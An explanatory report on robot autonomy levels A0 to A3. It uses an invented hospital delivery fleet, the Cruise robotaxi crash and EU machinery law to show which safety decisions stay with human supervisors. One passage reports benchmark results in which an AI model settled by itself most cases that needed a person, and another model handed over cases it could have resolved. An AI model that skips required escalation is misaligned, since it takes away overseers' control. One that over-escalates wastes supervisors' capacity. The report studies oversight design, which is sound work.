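# Robot autonomy levels A0 to A3: the oversight duties they leave to people, and where supervision by escalation fails

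## What the levels A0 to A3 mean

Autonomy levels grade how far a robot acts without a person. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that research on human–robot interaction has mostly used "autonomy" to mean the degree to which a robot works without an operator's continuous supervision or intervention. A robot's level therefore also determines which decisions a person still has to make. These include safety decisions, on which someone's physical safety depends, such as whether a robot may restart after a collision.

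A wheeled robot that carries meals and medicines between hospital wards can illustrate the four levels. At A0 a person drives it with a joystick and controls every movement. At A1 the person orders one action at a time (go to the lift, enter, turn left) and watches the robot carry it out. At A2 the robot makes the whole delivery by itself while a person watches live, beside it or on a screen, and can step in at any moment. At A3 the robot does its rounds with nobody watching. When it meets something it isn't allowed to settle alone, such as a patient lying on the corridor floor, it stops and calls someone at a desk, who looks through its cameras and decides what happens next.

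Hospitals already use machines of this kind. *ARC*, a paper on robot governance (Eide and Holt, 2026), cites the manufacturer Diligent Robotics, which reports that its robot Moxi has made more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. The worked example from here on is an invented hospital with 40 delivery robots at A3 and one remote desk that answers requests from all of them. All figures in the example are assumptions.

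The four working definitions are these:

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follows the controls; has at most built-in protective functions | Controls every movement |
| A1 | Carries out single actions | Commands or confirms each action, under continuous watch |
| A2 | Carries out whole tasks | Watches live and can step in at any moment |
| A3 | Works unwatched within stated conditions and calls a person when it reaches their limits | Answers the calls |

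The supervisor is the person who watches the machine or answers its calls, on site or remotely. A protective function is a safeguard that needs no human decision, such as stopping when someone comes too close.

A machine at A0 may still do some things by itself, and published scales disagree about whether that puts it at a higher level. In the Da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon teleoperates, control loops remove the shake from the instruments. *An Overview of Robotic Grippers* (2023) places it at level 1 on a scale that runs to 5. *A Review* (2021), a survey of robotics for offshore wind farms, also assigns level 1 to a teleoperated robot with collision avoidance or an automatic emergency stop. Under the working definitions, both machines are at A0 because a person still controls every movement.

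### Levels of Earned Autonomy

No published scheme appears to tie the exact labels A0 to A3 to both safety decisions and a fixed list of situations. The working definitions most closely follow Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA-1:2026), a proposal by the company Wybe Labs. It has six levels: teleoperated (A0), assisted execution (A1), supervised task autonomy (A2), conditional autonomy (A3), limited high autonomy (A4) and open autonomy (A5). Eide and Holt, who present the scheme for the company, explain that nobody can currently qualify a robot for A5 because the available evidence cannot yet support operation without any supervision or limits.

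LEA is a draft that Wybe Labs released in August 2026, with public comments open until 30 November. Eide and Holt describe it as neither an adopted standard nor a legally recognised mechanism. The working definitions use its order of levels, which suits the purpose well, but LEA gives them no authority.

In LEA, a level applies to what Wybe Labs calls a grant, which permits one identified robot to do one class of task at one site. The same robot can have several grants at different levels, since corridors may be easy for it in one building and hard in another. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts at A2, and the operator moves it to A3 only after a record of supervised work there. LEA also caps the level for tasks that involve close physical contact.

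### A scale built on user input

In *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos instead use the same four labels for how often a system needs input from its user: always, from time to time, not after some point, or never. They divide time into steps and write u(t) for the user's input in step t, with ⟨⟩ meaning no input.

| Level | Name | In words | In symbols |
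|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Non-autonomous | The user sends input in every step | ∀t: u(t) ≠ ⟨⟩ |
| A1 | Intermittent autonomous | After any step there is a later one with input and a later one without | ∀t ∃t′, t″ > t: u(t′) ≠ ⟨⟩ ∧ u(t″) = ⟨⟩ |
| A2 | Eventually autonomous | From some step on, the user sends nothing more | ∃t ∀t′ > t: u(t′) = ⟨⟩ |
| A3 | Fully autonomous | The user never sends anything | ∀t: u(t) = ⟨⟩ |

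A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate levels A1 to A3. It is at A1 if it cleans until it gets stuck and somebody has to free it. It is at A2 if it learns how to move on each type of floor until it no longer has the crashes that required help. It is at A3 if it needs only an initial goal to work from the start in a prescribed room whose floors and obstacles its designers could foresee. It may no longer be at A3 if the room changes in unforeseen ways. Kugele and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach A2 or A3 in the foreseeable future outside a highly restricted context. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) classifies robot vacuum cleaners differently, listing them under "human-out-of-the-loop", the highest of its own four levels.

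Nearly every working robot with a person somewhere in the background ends up in A1, which makes that level very wide. A system that needs input every second minute and one that needs it once in a million minutes, or about every 1.9 years, both satisfy the definition, because over endless time both receive endlessly many inputs. To separate them Kugele and colleagues add a ratio, alpha, which they compute over a finite stretch of time:

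α = (steps without user input) ÷ (all steps up to t)

The first system has an α of 0.5 and the second an α of 0.999999. If a robot in the example fleet works an eight-hour shift of 480 one-minute steps, and its only call occupies the supervisor for two minutes, its α is 478 ÷ 480, or about 0.996.

α is a useful measure of how much human attention a robot takes up, but it fails as a measure of safety. The written definitions of the levels depend on whether human input is necessary, while the formulas count only the input that arrives. The two agree as long as the robot calls every time it should. If the robot clips a patient's drip stand and drives on without calling, its α goes up, even though a person should have been asked to decide what to do. α also gives a tap on "continue" the same weight as a command that sends the robot down a different corridor, if each takes one step. Kugele and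 colleagues acknowledge that messages differ in information content and leave the matter to future work.

They also compare their scale with the best-known one, driving levels 0 to 5 from the engineering body SAE International. Driving level 0 corresponds to A0, and levels 1 and 2, where the car assists a driver, correspond to A1. Level 3, where the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over, corresponds to an α close to one in a limited setting such as a motorway. Levels 4 and 5 fall under A3. No driving level corresponds to A2.

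### What a buyer may get under the label A3

The two schemes give A3 conflicting definitions. In LEA, an A3 robot works for long periods without observation and notifies a responsible person when something goes wrong. For Kugele and colleagues, an A3 system needs nobody, and the LEA robot would be an A1 system with a high α. A hospital that reads "A3" in Kugele and colleagues' sense might see no reason to staff a desk to take the robots' calls. If the supplier meant LEA's A3, nobody will answer when a robot stops in a corridor and calls for help.

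Related fields give these labels other meanings. DNV GL, a company that sets technical rules for ships, describes the A0 to A4 scale that its competitor Bureau Veritas issued in 2019. *ARYA* (2026), which presents an AI architecture, uses levels A1 to A6. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) labels the International Maritime Organization's four degrees of ship autonomy A1 to A4.

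| Scheme | What A3 means in it | Nearest working definition |
|---|---|---|
| LEA-1:2026 | The robot works unobserved and notifies a responsible person of exceptions | A3 |
| Kugele and colleagues | The system needs no user input after its initial goal | None, since nobody is on call |
| Bureau Veritas | The system acts without waiting for confirmation; a person is always informed and can always take control | A2 |
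| *ARYA* | The system proposes an action and carries it out after a person approves | A1 |
| International Maritime Organization | A ship under remote control with no seafarers on board | A0 or A1 |

Bureau Veritas's guidance comes closest to what a supervisor needs because it states who makes the decisions at each degree. Its degrees are numbered about one step higher than the working definitions. A system at its A2 asks for confirmation before it acts, and A4 is the only degree at which a system acts without informing anyone, except in an emergency. The scale, as DNV GL reproduces it, contains no list of situations.

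Schemes from outside robotics supply that missing part. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) grades office and data-centre software. At its level 2, the software recommends actions from an explicit, bounded catalogue and a person decides on each. At level 3, the software carries out actions of low or moderate criticality by itself and escalates cases outside its domain. The operator must have enough capacity to handle the escalations. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers automated laboratories, keeps all safety-critical decisions with human operators at the lower levels. At intermediate levels, the laboratory system passes control upwards when it nears the edge of its domain or encounters something new.

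Level names are hardly more reliable than level numbers. *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment*, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers' guide for construction and farm machines, puts "supervised autonomy" at level 4, one step above "conditional automation", while LEA ranks "conditional" above "supervised". Another kind of scale leaves out the supervisor altogether. The chip designer Arm published one in September 2026, which *Robotics Capability Framework* (Takahashi, 2026) attributes to Arm's chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite. According to *Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (Spider's Web, 2026), the scale runs from robots that react by simple rules (RL0) to robots that improve their own strategies (RL5). A high grade on it shows what a robot can do but not who may decide, a distinction on which Eide and Holt base their whole proposal. A purchase contract is safer if it states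 who watches, who decides and what happens when nobody answers.

It should also spell these things out for each task. Kugele and colleagues treat autonomy as a property of individual functions; for example, a car may drive itself while its passengers choose the music. Bureau Veritas asks for a degree for every automation system on board and allows several degrees within one voyage. LEA's grants are consistent with this approach. Suppose the robots in the example hospital work at A3 in the ward corridors and at A2 in a newly opened wing, and a porter drives them by hand at A0 when a lift is out of order. Calling the whole fleet "A3" would leave out the A2 and A0 arrangements.

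All these scales descend from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which distinguished ten levels in the remote control of underwater vehicles. Up to level 6 the person is effectively in control, and from level 7 the automation takes over. Critics object that such scales, or levels of any kind, fit real work badly, but the scales are still used as a shorthand.

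### Escalation, operating conditions and the fallback state

An A3 robot is allowed to work unwatched only within its operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds, weather, people and tasks for which somebody has approved that level. The term for these conditions in the driving literature is "operational design domain". Broader conditions make autonomy harder to achieve; Kugele and colleagues contrast a drone that must fly in winds of 0 to 4 Beaufort with one that must fly in any weather. We assume the example fleet operates only in ward corridors and lifts, at walking pace, with closed containers, and not during a fire alarm.

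When the robot reaches the limits of these conditions, or meets a decision it is not allowed to make, it hands the decision to a supervisor. This is called an escalation, or a call. In escalation-based supervision, the person acts only when the robot calls, instead of watching it continuously as in A1 and A2. This relies on a catalogue, which is a list, fixed in advance, of the situations the robot can recognise and the response allowed for each. One entry could be "Person on the floor: stop, announce, call".

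Supervision by escalation lets one person look after many machines, but it can fail in two ways. In a missed escalation, the machine does not call a person when it should, and in a false escalation, it calls when no human decision is needed. Current AI models make both errors. In the tests of *EmbodiSafety* (2026), one Qwen3.5 model chose to recover by itself in 84.9% of the cases that required a person, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly avoided this error but handed over 22.2% of the cases it could have resolved. Telling the robot to call whenever it is unsure is not enough. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that uncertainty alone is unlikely to identify every dangerous situation, and that too many calls can overwhelm the people who answer them.

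Driving levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when nobody answers the system's call for a person to take over. According to Caltrans' *Table 5A-1. Automation Levels* (2025), a draft from California's transport department, a level 3 system drives on the expectation that the human "will respond appropriately to a request to intervene", while a level 4 system keeps performing the whole driving task even if the human does not. Working level A3 combines the call from driving level 3 with the level 4 principle that nobody's safety may depend on an answer. If no person has answered and the robot cannot continue, it must enter a fallback state, a predefined condition in which it can wait. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that handing control to a person takes time, and if the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

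LEA's five-step fallback ladder gives an idea of what entering such a state involves. After any exception, the robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person, and wait for a human to intervene, in that order. It should therefore already be in a safe position when the desk first hears of the problem.

A fallback state differs from an ordinary protective stop in how it ends. If a delivery robot halts because a visitor steps in front of it, it may drive on once the way is clear. *Physical AI* notes that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 allows robots to resume automatically after some protective stops, under defined conditions. If the robot has hit the visitor, it has to stay where it is until a supervisor has looked at the scene and decided whether it may move.

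## Dividing safety decisions between the machine and the person

Assume that the example hospital's 40 delivery robots work round the clock, travel at up to 1.2 metres per second, and each make about 50 safety-relevant decisions an hour, most of them as minor as slowing down for someone coming out of a doorway. When all 40 are working, they make 2,000 decisions an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. Nobody at the remote desk can handle these one at a time, so the hospital has to settle in advance which decisions the robots make alone and which wait for a person.

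### Seven decisions

Seven decisions cover most of the moments at which a robot could hurt someone:

1. Start a task or enter an area.
2. Slow down or stop for a person.
3. Go round an obstacle, such as a parked bed.
4. Continue after an anomaly, meaning something unexpected without a collision, such as a slipping wheel or two sensors that disagree.
5. Restart after a protective stop, or after contact with a person or an object.
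6. Change the limits on speed, force or area.
7. Work outside the operating conditions.

The table below shows who makes each safety decision. This division is the report's own synthesis, based on the working definitions of A0 to A3 and the sources discussed after the table; no standard prescribes it. "Watcher" means the supervisor who watches live at A2, and "desk" means the supervisor who answers calls at A3.

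| Decision | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a task or enter an area | Person | Person, for each action | Person starts the task; machine enters approved areas on the way | Machine, within the operating conditions |
| Slow or stop for a person | Person and machine | Person and machine | Watcher and machine | Machine, without relying on anyone; people can stop it too |
| Go round an obstacle | Person | Person | Machine; watcher can overrule it | Machine, within set limits |
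| Continue after an anomaly | Person | Person | Watcher | Machine if the catalogue allows it; otherwise desk, after a call |
| Restart after a protective stop or contact | Person | Person | Watcher, who may simply let it drive on after a stop without contact | Machine after a stop without contact; desk after contact |
| Change limits on speed, force or area | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Work outside the operating conditions | Person | Person | Person | Person |

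Some cells are debatable. Cautious site managers might want a person to release every task even at A3. The entry for starting a task at A2 follows AEM's guide for construction and farm machines, in which a machine under active supervision needs its operator to begin and complete a task.

### Stopping

Every level leaves some of the stopping to the machine because people often react too slowly. If a visitor steps out two metres ahead of a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, the robot reaches the visitor in 1.7 seconds. For this reason, a survey of robot safety, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protection on the robot itself and requires that protection to keep working when remote services fail. It describes people as better suited to ambiguous cases, choosing how to recover, and serious decisions that leave enough time to think.

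People also keep the power to stop the robot, because a machine can overlook someone. At A0, the working definition permits a protective function, but the table requires one. Without one, a porter who steers the robot by joystick through its front camera may hit a child he can't see beside the rear wheel.

Stopping is dangerous for some robots. *Physical AI* notes that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and that cutting the power can release whatever a robot is holding up. The machine is therefore responsible for whatever movement brings that particular robot into a safe condition. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) quotes a requirement that a system exceeding its safety threshold either take protective action, such as an avoidance manoeuvre or a stop, or request that the operator take control. At A3, a request alone is not enough because the operator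 may be busy with another robot.

### Limits and operating conditions

People set the limits on speed, force and area because the machine's other decisions are acceptable only within those limits. A hospital that has tested its robots' braking only at 1.2 metres per second doesn't know how they brake at 2. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes an "action envelope" for defences that have to act faster than anyone can approve them. An accountable person defines beforehand what the machine may do at speed and within which bounds. A person must always decide whether to change the envelope, disable a control, retrain or replace a model, accept a remaining risk or sign off an incident. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes the same arrangement for robots in critical infrastructure, where people set the goals, the safety limits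 and the thresholds for escalation.

The supervisor at the desk shouldn't change the robot's limits. When a robot is blocking a corridor and a nurse is on the phone, raising the force limit may look like a quick fix. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* assigns the envelope of limits to an accountable owner, whose role is separate from that of the people who approve single actions.

A machine may tighten its own limits, for example by slowing down in a crowd, but may not loosen them on its own. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a design for software agents, an agent automatically loses a skill's level when quality declines, but promotion requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation. Similarly, under LEA, a grant that fails its conditions drops one level without a human decision. A robot at A3 would drop to A2, which requires somebody to watch live. At three in the morning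 there may be nobody free to do that, and the robot then has to stay where it is.

People keep the work that falls outside the operating conditions because nobody has approved the machine for it. The conditions must therefore be precise enough to show when the robot has left them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rejects "indoor operation" as too broad and asks for details such as payload, workspace, how close people come, communications and the kind of supervision. Suppose repairs close a corridor in the example hospital and the only detour is through a basement where the robot isn't approved to operate. Staff at the desk may not tell the robot to carry on alone, but they can cancel the delivery or send a porter to drive it by hand.

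### Continuing and restarting

A2 and A3 differ most in what happens after something goes wrong. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi had no driver on board and nobody watching it continuously by remote link, so it was closer to A3 than A2.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi braked, hit a woman, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It was already pulling over by the time remote staff connected, and it came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. The technical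 investigators conceded that an attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was supposed to choose between pulling over and staying put, depending on the kind of collision. It wrongly classified this one as a side collision. Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car still in the same situation. Koopman instead wanted the car to need at least an override from the remote staff before it moved again, because it had recent data suggesting that it had struck a pedestrian and lost track of her.

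Cruise's update improves the machine's judgement of collisions and, as the company describes it, leaves the decision to restart with the machine. Koopman's safeguard gives that decision to a person. Waiting for a person adds risk on a road, where a stationary car may cause a second crash, which is presumably why Cruise wanted its cars to pull over at all. In a ward corridor, a stationary robot usually only blocks the passage. The table therefore assigns every restart after contact to the desk, however light the robot estimates the contact to be.

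At A2, the person watching would have seen the woman go under the car and could have kept it stationary, however the software classified the collision. At A3, the people at the desk know only what the machine has recognised and reported. A rule that a person decides what happens after contact therefore still depends on the machine detecting the contact and staying still while it waits.

A robot can decide more for itself when an anomaly is smaller. *EmbodiSafety* says a person is needed when damage is ongoing, the state is irreversible, or the robot has no reliable remedy of its own. A delivery robot whose wheel slips on a wet patch may back away and try again, but one whose container is leaking onto the floor has to call a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a robot should resume only once the cause has gone and the robot has renewed authority to proceed. It also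 recommends limiting automatic attempts, since repeated tries add contact, wear and delay.

### Tests for moving a decision to the machine

Four tests help to decide whether the machine may make a decision: how quickly it must be made, whether anyone can reverse it, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the machine can recognise the case. These tests adapt the criteria in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which also considers whether an attacker can manipulate the information the machine acts on.

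That paper measures urgency by dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below one, a person cannot approve each action in time, so the machine must either act within set limits or the action must not be automated. For the visitor who steps out two metres ahead, the time available is 1.7 seconds. If the desk took five seconds to connect, roughly what Cruise's remote staff needed, the ratio would be about a third even without counting the time needed to look at the picture. After a collision, when the robot is standing still, a person usually has time to look.

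*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical plant. A robot that takes the wrong way round a bed can drive back, but if it pushes over an unsteady patient, nobody can undo the fall.

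An action can also become irreversible while a request waits. *SARC* (2026), a framework for software agents, defines a reversibility window as the time within which someone can undo an action before doing so becomes harder. If no operator can deal with a request within that window, the system must treat it as denied. Under this rule, a delivery robot that asked to move after a collision would stay still if no operator answered in time. That is a good default, but staying still can also hurt someone, as when Cruise's car came to rest with a tyre on the woman's leg. Ward staff therefore need a way to free a trapped person without waiting for the desk.

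People can keep a decision that a machine is capable of making if a mistake would have severe consequences. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil describe an AI system that helps oil-field engineers interpret reports and size equipment. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it is only allowed to advise, because a wrong conclusion could endanger people and physical actions in the field are largely irreversible. A second system, which repairs gaps in drilling data, does act under supervision, and staff can check and reverse its repairs.

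Recognition is the hardest test to pass. Cruise's software could already make the car stay put, but it failed to recognise that the situation called for it. A good record doesn't prove that a robot will recognise a rare case. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even running nonstop at full speed, the 40 hospital robots together would need more than ten years to cover 10 million miles. A separate check on the robot's judgement is worth more than a few months without incidents, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* favours simple mechanisms that don't share the acting model's errors. For a delivery robot, that could be a contact strip that stops the wheels when something presses on it, whatever the cameras show.

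Together the tests lead to these rules:

- If a person would be too slow and the machine reliably recognises the case, the machine decides, within limits that people have set.
- If there is time and a mistake would be severe or irreversible, a person decides.
- If a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, and the machine recognises the case, the machine may decide.
- If a person would be too slow and the machine can't recognise the case either, someone has to change the task, for instance by lowering the speed or closing the area to the public.

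In some cases there is time for a person to decide, but the machine can't recognise the case. Leaving such a case to the desk could lead to a missed escalation. If the case is dangerous, the hospital needs either a person watching live, which means A2 or lower, or operating conditions that exclude the case.

### LEA's caps

LEA also sets ceilings that apply however well a robot performs. Eide and Holt base some on how closely the task involves people's bodies and others on how the robot's software may change.

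| Task or software | Highest level under LEA |
|---|---|
| Physical assistance to a person | A2, with mandatory live supervision |
| Clinical actions and others performed on the body | A1 |
| Frozen software | A4 |
| Updates only after a controlled release | A4 |
| Learning on site | A3 |
| Learning across a fleet | A2, unless each site controls the updates |

If a task falls under both sets, the lower ceiling should apply. Tasks that involve only being near people and interacting with them have no ceiling of their own. In clinical work, the robot is at most an instrument, and the action remains that of authorised healthcare staff, who supervise it continuously.

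Eide and Holt explain the ceilings on contact by arguing that physical assistance requires situational context, which autonomous systems can't reliably provide without live human oversight. They cite Saplacan and Tørresen's *Older people's perceptions of social robots in domestic and care settings* (2022), but people's perceptions of robots are weak evidence about what robots can sense, so the ceilings look more like a cautious policy than a measured boundary. The tests above still support the ceilings, because a patient whom a robot is helping out of bed can fall within a second, and the injury may be permanent.

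The argument for the ceilings on learning is that an approval may no longer fit the robot a month later. A robot that learns on site keeps changing after its assessment, and fleet learning can also bring in changes from places the hospital has never inspected. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly warns that adaptation in the field may improve performance while weakening validated safety constraints. It asks for version records and evidence that the remaining risk is still acceptable.

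Under LEA, the hospital's robots could operate at A3 if they never touch patients on purpose and receive new software only through controlled releases. If the hospital wanted them to offer unsteady patients an arm, that task would drop to A2, with someone watching live. Deliveries would also drop to A2 if the supplier let the robots learn from all its customers' fleets, unless the hospital controlled what reached its own machines.

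Carrying medicine doesn't give a robot permission to administer it. In one of Eide and Holt's examples, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot should recognise that it has no authority to provide it, decline politely, call the nursing staff and record the exchange. A delivery robot with a locked medicine box should do the same when a patient asks it to open the box.

### The hospital's table at A3

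The general table is not yet specific enough for a night shift to use. This is a possible version for the ward corridors and lifts, and all its details are assumptions.

| Decision | What the robot settles alone | What a person settles |
|---|---|---|
| Start a task or enter an area | Accepts orders and uses approved corridors and lifts | Ward staff place the orders; the desk can close a ward to the robots |
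| Slow or stop for a person | Always slows or stops without asking | Anyone nearby can press the stop button; the desk can stop one robot or all |
| Go round an obstacle | Passes slowly if the gap is wide enough | The desk decides if there is no safe gap or someone is on the floor |
| Continue after an anomaly | Makes up to two further attempts if the catalogue lists the anomaly as harmless | The desk decides in all other cases, such as a leak or a lost position |
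| Restart after a protective stop or contact | Drives on after a stop without contact, once the way is clear | The desk decides after any contact |
| Change limits on speed, force or area | May go slower than 1.2 metres per second | A named safety manager changes limits, in writing; the desk can't |
| Work outside the operating conditions | Enters its fallback state and calls | The desk cancels the task or sends a porter to drive at A0 |

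Most of the 2,000 hourly decisions concern people and obstacles in the corridor, and the robots make nearly all of these themselves. If one decision in a hundred still reached the desk, the desk would receive 20 calls an hour, or one every three minutes on average. The catalogue therefore affects staffing as well as safety. Legal duties may also require people to take back some of these decisions.

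*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends checking, before a robot acts, its health and configuration, its surroundings, the necessary permissions, and whether supervision and a fallback are available. The task can then be permitted, restricted, refused or escalated. In the hospital, a robot that has lost its connection to the desk shouldn't start a new delivery, even if the corridor is empty and it could easily find the way, because it could no longer call the desk for help.

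The desk needs enough information to decide whether a robot can restart after contact. Cruise's car sent its remote staff a three-second video of the collision itself. Koopman reports that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and staff would have needed that picture to judge whether the car could move. According to *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, the data after a failure must let the operator gather evidence that confirms or rules out an explanation. The hospital's desk should therefore have a live view of the floor on all sides of the robot and a way to talk to someone on the ward. If staff at the desk can't see under the robot, they should send someone to look.

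For each handover, the desk and the robot should also record who had control, when that changed, what the supervisor could see, and whether the supervisor took over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that without this record, each side may rely on the other to act.

### Whether autonomy has levels at all

In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, a paper on autonomous ships, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) reject the idea of grading autonomy. They treat a process as either autonomous or not, and count it as autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to run under certain conditions without human assistance.

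Their example is a ship's autopilot. It steers autonomously on open water when there is no obstacle ahead for long enough. Among obstacles it makes the same movements, but it is only automatic because an officer has to keep judging whether it is still safe. If the crew connect a radar that warns the officer early enough of a possible collision, the autopilot is autonomous among obstacles as well. Its steering function is the same in all three cases, so a level assigned to the autopilot alone would not show whether an officer has to keep judging safety.

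They also object that a ship has many processes. Fire protection may have to run autonomously for the whole voyage, but navigation only in waters where the warning comes in time. They add that many scales describe how a person controls a machine, from moving the levers to vetoing its proposals, and that the person is still in control in all these cases. By that standard, of the four levels, only A3 is autonomous, and only where the robot can warn someone early enough.

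The table of seven decisions partly supports them. Three of its rows hardly change between A0 and A3: the machine can always stop, and people always set the limits and decide about work outside the operating conditions. A robot at A2 isn't two thirds of the way to A3 in any measurable sense. The official robot vocabulary, ISO 8373:2021, doesn't provide a measure either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *nobody knows what a robot is* notes that the standard relates the degree of autonomy to a particular application and gives little guidance on how to assess it.

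A level can still be useful as shorthand for a completed table. "A3 in the ward corridors" then stands for seven answers and the conditions under which they hold, and a supervisor starting a shift can tell from it whether to watch a screen or wait for calls. Rødseth and Wennersberg also need such a shorthand, and they propose three named modes of cooperation that serve the same practical purpose. In the first, the operator controls the ship and must be able to intervene at once. In the second, the automation can steer but the operator has to stay attentive. In the third, the automation is in control and alerts the operator before it needs help, much as at A3.

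A level used in this way records a permission, so it doesn't need to measure anything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly treats the level as a deliberate design decision, separate from what an agent can do and where it works. Treating the level as a permission answers the complaint that autonomy has no natural scale, but it doesn't make levels comparable between sites. A second hospital could also call its fleet A3 while letting its robots drive on after a light touch, and anyone comparing the two would have to read the row on restarting to find the difference.

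## What laws and safety standards require of a supervisor

The law already settles some of the answers in the hospital's table. If the hospital is in the European Union, product law for machines determines what a remote supervisor must see and which commands a robot may accept. The AI Act could add duties, but a change in July 2026 removed most of them for AI built into machines. Neither law sets a deadline for a supervisor to answer a call. California sets such deadlines for driverless vehicles, but they apply to calls from emergency services, not from the vehicles.

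### The supervisor in EU machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It governs design and construction, so its duties fall on manufacturers, not on the supervisor. A hospital that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer. If a hospital buys robots before the regulation applies, it can write the new requirements into the contract.

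The regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising "autonomous mobile machinery". Such machinery has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work throughout its area without an operator's permanent interaction. The supervisor works through a "supervisory function", a device for "remote non permanent surveillance" that delivers information or alerts and accepts limited orders. This comes close to working at level A3. A robot at A2 may fall into the same class even if someone is watching it, because the definition depends on whether the safety functions need a person.

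The limited orders are to stop the machine, start it, and move it to a safe position and a safe state. The table below applies this list to commands the hospital's desk might want to give. The regulation doesn't discuss these cases, so the right-hand column is an interpretation of its wording.

| What the desk wants to do | Is it a permitted supervisory command? |
|---|---|
| Stop a robot | Yes |
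| Start it again after a stop | Yes, if the supervisor can see enough |
| Move it out of a lift doorway to a safe spot | Yes, if the supervisor can see enough |
| Send it down a different corridor | Not on the list |
| Steer it along the corridor by joystick | No; this is remote control by a driver |
| Raise its speed or force limit | No |

The entry on corridors is the awkward one because choosing another route is an obvious way to help a stuck robot. A manufacturer might treat a new route as a new delivery order, which reaches the robot through a different system. The hospital should ask its supplier whether a new route counts as a new order before the desk comes to depend on rerouting.

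Under the regulation, anyone who steers the robot, whether on foot or at a remote screen, is its "driver". A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The regulation gives no figure for that time. If a porter walks beside the robot and drives it by hand, the robot may move only while the porter keeps operating the control.

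The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to accept the three remote orders only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. A robot that sent only a short clip of a collision, as Cruise's car did, would have to reject an order to restart. Read literally, the condition also covers the stop order, so a supervisor whose video feed had failed couldn't stop the robot remotely. The legislators almost certainly didn't intend that, and manufacturers will need guidance on it.

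The information must also alert the supervisor to present or impending "unforeseen or dangerous situations" that require intervention. A catalogue of situations can't guarantee such alerts, because it can't include situations nobody foresaw.

If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. A lost connection presumably makes the function inactive. The hospital's rule that a disconnected robot may not start a new delivery would then be too lenient, because the robot would also have to break off its current delivery. It can't just stop where it is, because the regulation also prohibits network failures from leading to hazardous situations, and a robot standing in a fire door could create one. Going to its fallback state would satisfy both requirements. It is less clear whether the function becomes inactive when nobody is at the desk. The definition describes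 a device and doesn't require a person to be looking at the screen at a given moment.

A robot's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a supervisor's remote command. Depending on the risk assessment, an autonomous mobile machine must also work inside a guarded enclosure, detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or do both. Nobody can fence off a ward corridor, so the delivery robots need detection. If a supervisor orders a robot to start while a child is standing in front of it, the robot has to stay where it is.

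The regulation is looser than the hospital's own rule, which lets only the desk restart a robot after contact with a person. Under the regulation, a stopped machine may normally restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, but a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. This exception makes no separate provision for contact with a person, so a manufacturer could argue from its risk assessment that a robot may drive on after a light touch.

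The regulation is stricter on safety limits than the hospital's table. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The hospital's safety manager may lower the robots' speed, but may raise it only within the range the manufacturer assessed.

The regulation's general section on stopping requires an emergency stop that is available at all times, but that section doesn't apply to the travelling function of mobile machines, which has its own rules on braking. The requirement would therefore cover a robot's lifting arm but not its wheels. If the hospital wants anyone nearby to be able to halt a moving robot, it should specify a stop button in its contract.

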